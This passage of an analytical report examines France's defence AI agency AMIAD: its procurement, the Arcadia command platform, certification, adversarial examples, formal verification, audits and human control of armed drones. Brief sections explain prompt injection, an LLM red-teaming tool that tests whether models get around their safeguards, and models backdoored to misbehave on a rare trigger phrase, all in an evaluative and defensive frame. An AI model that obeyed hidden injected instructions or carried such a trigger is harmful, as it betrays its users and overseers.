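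No purchase under the procedure appears to have been made public. The details may be secret, or AMIAD may still be preparing the new arrangements. The promised change from months to weeks cannot be confirmed until the ministry gives an example with dates.

The procedure also poses a risk to sovereignty. If officials can award contracts quickly to a few trusted companies, the ministry may become dependent on them, even if all of them are French. Using the time saved to keep several suppliers available would help.

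### The scale of foreign spending

France aims to lead Europe in military AI and to be among the top three in the world. It plans to spend 2 billion euros on AI and data. The AI strategy's share of this was 130 million euros in 2024 and should double by 2030, according to *Army Recognition*. By comparison, the American defence department has awarded large digital companies contracts worth around 200 million dollars, according to Ifri (2026), a French research institute.

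The larger totals are less reliable. At Rondepierre's hearing, one deputy put planned American investment at 200 billion dollars over ten years, while another said the big technology companies alone spent that much every year. These figures mix civilian and military spending, but France spends far less by any plausible count.

Rondepierre accepted the gap as a constraint. He said his money and staff were enough for his mission at that stage, and that AMIAD would have done a good part of its job if 300 experts could deliver what private companies achieve. More machines would let his engineers try ideas faster. He also hoped to get results by having civilian AI companies and traditional arms manufacturers work together. As a director who answers to the minister, he was unlikely to complain about his budget in public, so his statement is weak evidence that the budget is sufficient.

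His reply is more convincing for some aims than for others. AMIAD can adapt existing models and install them in French equipment without matching American spending, but developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch or replacing Nvidia would be much harder. Rondepierre called France clearly the leader in Europe, though he admitted in the same interview that countries reveal too little about their military AI to allow firm comparisons.

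### Arcadia

Arcadia is the general staff's planned command platform, which uses AI to help officers interpret data and decide faster. AMIAD's part in it is unclear. Arcadia's backers want an alternative to the Maven Smart System, which is made by the American company Palantir and already in use at NATO. According to Euronews (2026), Mistral AI, Safran, Thales and Airbus are among the companies that helped develop Arcadia.

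The French army tried Arcadia in two exercises, Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, according to Defence24. The army then planned to test it with allies at a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or look for other solutions, in remarks reproduced by UNDEF, Argentina's defence university. *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the forces showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September, but that it will not enter service before the end of 2027. NATO will therefore have at least another year to get used to Maven.

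Arcadia failed to win European funding in October. According to Fauroux (2026), in *IA militaire*, the winning projects brought together about ten manufacturers from several countries, while Arcadia was too French "for the time being". Using mostly French suppliers gives Paris more control, but it gives other countries little reason to pay for the system or use it. If few allies adopt Arcadia, French officers may still need Maven to work with them.

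Rondepierre had acknowledged part of this problem in 2025, when he told deputies that defence AI would need a European dimension, at least on the industrial side, and that working with allied systems was an unavoidable constraint. That points towards bringing foreign partners into Arcadia, though the ministry does not appear to have announced such a change since the refusal. The phrase "for the time being" leaves room for another application. If a partner supplied an essential part, France would have to accept one more dependence, but it would be a European one, and France would have some say over it in return.

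### Open architectures and the DGA's contracts

Arcadia could also leave the state dependent on a French company. Thales built a rival to Maven in five months and plans to bid for every layer of the platform, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). If one company supplied the data store, the AI and the screens that officers use, the ministry might find it slow and expensive to replace any of them. Competition from newer companies may help the ministry avoid this.

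Patrick Pailloux, the head of the DGA, is trying to deal with the problem through the review of contract clauses that La Lettre reported in November 2026. Under an open architecture, the main contractor would have to document how other software can exchange data and commands with its system. In the naval example, AMIAD could then replace the Mistral model without asking the shipbuilder to redesign the command system.

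Rondepierre had asked for something similar in January 2025, when he told deputies that engineers had to design ships and aircraft differently so that these could carry algorithms from smaller companies, and that the ministry had to change what it specified and bought. The new clauses would answer that request, but how much they achieve will depend on their details. A contractor could publish an interface and still charge heavily for testing each new component, or refuse to guarantee the safety of the whole system once someone else had changed it. The clauses may also do little for equipment already under contract unless the DGA renegotiates, and warships and combat aircraft stay in service for decades.

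## What does "trusted" mean, and how are robustness and security checked?

For the ministry, a trusted AI system must work reliably and resist attack, and a commander must remain responsible for what it does. A system can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a drone detector that is right 99 times in 100 on a test range may still miss a drone with a pattern painted on it. Another detector may be very hard to fool but too fast for an officer to supervise.

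The ministry does not appear to have defined reliability, security and command responsibility in a single text. The main source on reliability is the instruction of September 2024, which covers quality control and certification at AMIAD. The instruction also gives the agency security experts. *Sécurisation de l’intelligence artificielle* (Ministère des Armées, 2025), a communiqué of 30 April, describes the kinds of attack that worry the ministry. The main text on command responsibility is the defence ethics committee's opinion on military AI, which is only advisory.

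### What AMIAD can check

The Ministère des Armées instruction provides for labelling and certification in addition to the director's expert opinions. The quality cell that checks AMIAD's own products also sets the method for evaluating outside products. The agency's security experts take part in development and are supposed to adapt the whole ministry's security procedures to AI.

Certification may be the strongest of these powers, but it is also the vaguest. AMIAD certifies products "le cas échéant" (where appropriate), and the instruction does not list the cases or criteria. It is also unclear how long a certificate would last, or whether a system without one could enter service. Duration matters more for AI than for a rifle, because engineers can retrain a model every few weeks and each new version may fail in new ways.

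It is doubtful that AMIAD can certify its own products impartially. The quality cell belongs to the project management sub-directorate, whose head is also responsible for deadlines and deployment. If the cell finds a serious fault just before delivery, that same head has to explain the delay. The international standard for product certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065, bars them from designing or making what they certify. AMIAD may not have to follow that standard, but its arrangement is far from civilian practice. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems made only for military use, so no civilian regulator checks them either.

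Keeping the work inside AMIAD is defensible, because few engineers have both the skills and the clearance, and those who build models often know best how they fail. The armed forces also provide some check, because they can refuse a product. AMIAD has less of a conflict of interest when it evaluates a company's system, unless it has a competing product. Its certificates for its own products would be more convincing if another service, such as the DGA, repeated the tests.

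AMIAD does not appear to have published a label, a certification method or a test result. It has good reason to keep test results secret, because a list of a detector's weaknesses would help an enemy. A general method is less sensitive, and AMIAD could probably publish the types of attack every product must face without revealing much about any one system.

### How a tiny change can fool a model

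An attacker can defeat an AI system by changing the image or sound that reaches it, without breaking into the networks and machines that ordinary computer security protects. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes the usual way to create one. The attacker searches among inputs close to the original for the one that maximises the model's error, measured against the correct answer.

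Suppose a simple detector looks for military vehicles in photographs of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results and a constant, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. For one photograph of a real vehicle, the total is +1.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which a person would probably not notice. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. Across 10,000 pixels the score falls by 2, from +1 to −1, and the detector misses the vehicle.

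Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because most of the changes cancel out. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.02. Changing the answer would take a shift fifty times larger, so engineers could try millions of noisy photographs without finding the fault.

Real neural networks are more complicated than this detector, but small changes can add up in them in much the same way. An enemy on a battlefield can rarely control every pixel that a French camera records. Painting a pattern on a vehicle or sticking a patch on it is easier, and makes a large change to a small part of the image.

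### What testing and formal verification can show

A model *f* is robust at an input *x*, up to a distance ε, if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x′* within distance ε of *x*. This means that no change of size ε or less alters the class the model assigns. In the vehicle example, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel.

Formal verification tries to prove this property for all the inputs. For the simple detector, the proof takes one line. The weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 200, so changes of up to ε can lower the score by at most 200ε. If ε is 0.004, the score cannot fall below 0.2, and the detector will report a vehicle in every altered version of the photograph within that limit. The guarantee ends at 0.005, where the score can reach zero.

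Neural networks are harder to check because they pass numbers through many layers that do more than add and multiply. A common approach is to calculate a range that must contain each layer's output, then use that range to calculate the next layer's. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two parts of a network always output the same number as each other, between 0 and 1, and the next part subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks the two ranges separately will calculate a range of −1 to 1. The tool may therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust. More exact calculations take longer.

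| Check | What engineers do | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Run the model on recorded cases | How often it is right on similar cases | New places, weather and equipment |
| Attack testing | Search for small changes that cause errors | This search found no successful attack | A better search might find one |
| Formal verification | Calculate what every input within ε can do | No change within ε alters the class | Larger changes, and whether the original answer was right |

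Verification cannot replace ordinary testing, because a detector that reports a vehicle in every photograph is perfectly robust but useless. Developers can make a model harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples, but they then have to check the retrained model.

### The CEA's tools and the ministry's competition

The CEA's digital systems laboratory, CEA-List, has developed two tools for these problems. PyRAT formally verifies neural networks against changes too small to notice. PARTICUL is meant to catch more visible changes, such as patches. It learns which parts recur in a set of data and uses them to calculate a confidence score for new data. The score is a warning and not a proof, but it addresses attacks that are easier to carry out in the field.

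The ministry honoured the pair on 30 April 2025 in a challenge on securing AI. The defence innovation agency and the cyber defence command organised the challenge, and more than ten companies and laboratories took part. AMIAD and the DGA supplied experts to the jury, but AMIAD did not build the tools.

The other winner was BET, a set of tools from the French company PRISM Eval for testing large language models. BET Eval combines basic attack techniques to see whether a model will produce dangerous content, reveal sensitive information or get around its own safeguards. This differs from verification based on a small distance, which suits images better than text because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of an order. The Ministère des Armées communiqué gives the ministry's internal chatbot as an example of a large language model, but does not report a test of it.

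The ministry published no scores for any of the three tools. For PyRAT, the most useful figures would be the size of the networks it can handle and the largest ε for which it can prove them robust. It is unclear whether AMIAD has since used any of the tools on its own products.

### AMIAD's own research

AMIAD has a research group on trustworthy AI, led by Gianni Franchi, who is also a professor at ENSTA. The group studies uncertainty, explanations of models' decisions, attacks on models, deepfake detection, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. These subjects fit the ministry's concerns well, but few published results deal directly with robustness or security.

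Franchi's recent papers, as listed by IP Paris, the group of engineering schools that includes ENSTA, are mostly on related subjects. Two are surveys, one of explainability (October 2025) and one of anomaly detection (February 2026). A January 2026 paper covers models that first identify concepts a person can recognise and then use them to reach an answer. Another from the same month tests explanations of AI decisions against human evaluations. Franchi has two employers, so some of these papers may not be AMIAD work.

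*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software framework that Franchi co-authored, comes closer to what a commander needs. It compares ways of making a model's confidence match its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. On Adiac, a public data set on microscopic algae, a standard network was right 76.34% of the time, and a Bayesian version, which uses a spread of likely values for each weight, was right 78.01% of the time. The Bayesian version also had a lower error rate in telling familiar from unfamiliar data, at 29.82% against 34.39%.

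To achieve this improvement, the Bayesian network needed 16 times as much computation, which a small drone may not have the power to run. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was also slightly larger, at 6.94 points against 5.84 for the other network. On Beef, a public set of food measurements, the gap was about 21 points for both networks. These results are limited evidence of performance on military sensors, on which AMIAD does not appear to have published a comparable test.

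### Auditing models from outside

Rondepierre told deputies in January 2025 that AMIAD audits outside tools for "security and alignment" in order to know precisely what is inside them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2025). He did not define alignment, which usually means that a model does what its developers and users intend. For a planning assistant, a security test might check whether a hidden instruction in a document can make the assistant reveal secret data. An alignment test might check whether it refuses legitimate military questions or favours a foreign government's position.

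AMIAD has not made public which models it has audited, what tests it uses or what score a model needs to pass. It is also unclear whether the agency has ever rejected a model, or whether it repeats the audit when a supplier such as Mistral AI delivers a new version.

His stated aim is probably unachievable for large models. AMIAD's engineers can check the files for malicious code and test a model's behaviour, but they cannot work out everything it will do from its billions of weights. If someone has trained a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, an auditor who never tries that phrase may miss the problem. The audit can lower that risk, and running the model on a closed network limits the damage if the audit misses something.

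### Human control

Rondepierre said a commander can control an armed drone either by approving the decision to fire or by giving the drone clear orders in advance about when it may fire. He presented the second option as a response to heavy jamming, when nobody can reach the drone at the moment of the strike and the commander must already have decided where and how it may act. Rondepierre added that the choice was not his to make.

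Orders given in advance can leave a human responsible, but only if the commander can predict their effects. Suppose an order allows a drone to attack tanks in an area that contains 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The drone's software recognises 99% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. It would pick out about 10 of each, so half its targets would be civilian. In an area with only tanks, all its targets would be tanks. A commander who knew only the 99% figure could not judge the order properly.

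States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including France, must review whether new weapons are lawful. Rondepierre did not think AI undermined these reviews, but said it changed the kind of proof they require. He gave no examples, but a review of the drone would probably need error rates for each type of terrain and target, evidence of how the system behaves under attack, and limits on where it may operate. He personally doubted that more regulation was necessary, and thought any new rules should cover how AI is used, as the AI Act does for civilian AI.

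He also told deputies that engineers know "very exactly" what their systems will do and can explain it. Adversarial examples are strong evidence against that claim, because they cause errors that a model's designers did not expect.

The ethics committee visited AMIAD in 2024. When the deputy Sébastien Saint-Pasteur asked him whether the committee was enough, given the speed of change, he declined to judge, but said he could give deputies concrete proof that AMIAD had followed the ethical approach for any particular system they asked about. This offer is useful, and there is no public sign that deputies have taken it up.

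The deputy Catherine Hervieu said that Israeli operators reportedly looked only very briefly at targets suggested by AI before ordering strikes, and asked what AMIAD had learned from this. A human then formally makes every decision, but may contribute very little to it. For example, an officer who receives 120 suggested targets an hour has 30 seconds for each.

Rondepierre would not comment on international events. He accepted that one purpose of AI was to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and that humans could no longer keep up if the cycle approached zero. He said this was not inevitable, because people choose how to design and use the tools, and AMIAD designs them with the forces so that they can still make meaningful decisions.

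The answer identifies the right place to act but sets no standard. AMIAD could require a minimum review time, record how often officers reject a suggestion, or insert known errors during exercises and count how many the officers catch. There will also be pressure to reduce human review. According to Theatrum Belli's *Repenser la cybersécurité à l’ère de l’IA de défense*, Emmanuel Chiva, who headed the DGA until November 2025, expected AI to let machines make decisions in real time and relieve people of dangerous or low-value tasks.

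### ICAID

On 12 November 2026, the ministry announced the planned International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID) in Rennes. Its common evaluation methods are meant to let allies understand the limits of one another's systems and use those systems together. Its experts will also share good practice and lessons from operations. Le Monde Informatique put the planned staff at 34 or more, civilian and military, including 17 French.

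ICAID could partly make up for AMIAD's lack of independence if foreign experts helped write the tests that French products must pass. But it will not be fully separate from AMIAD. Rondepierre sought support for it abroad, and the ministry chose his deputy, Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, to present it, according to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026). The ministry has not said whether ICAID will publish its methods.

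France first planned the centre as a NATO centre of excellence, a specialist body that member countries run and the alliance accredits. In October 2026, La Lettre reported in *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* that London, Berlin and Rome supported the plan, after early American resistance, but that NATO was cutting back its centres. La Lettre still expected a NATO decision by Christmas. Three weeks later, France was going ahead without waiting for NATO to lift its freeze on new centres, though it still hopes for accreditation.

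The ministry invited 22 nations to a founding conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden said they intended to join, according to onvista's *Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung* (2026). Britain was not among them, despite the support that La Lettre had reported. According to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026), the ministry said that the participants must now draft the founding texts and that it wants the centre fully operational during 2027. The countries are due to meet again in March to formalise their commitments. Funding was still unsettled a week before the conference, and the reported parts of the ministry's statement afterwards did not mention it.
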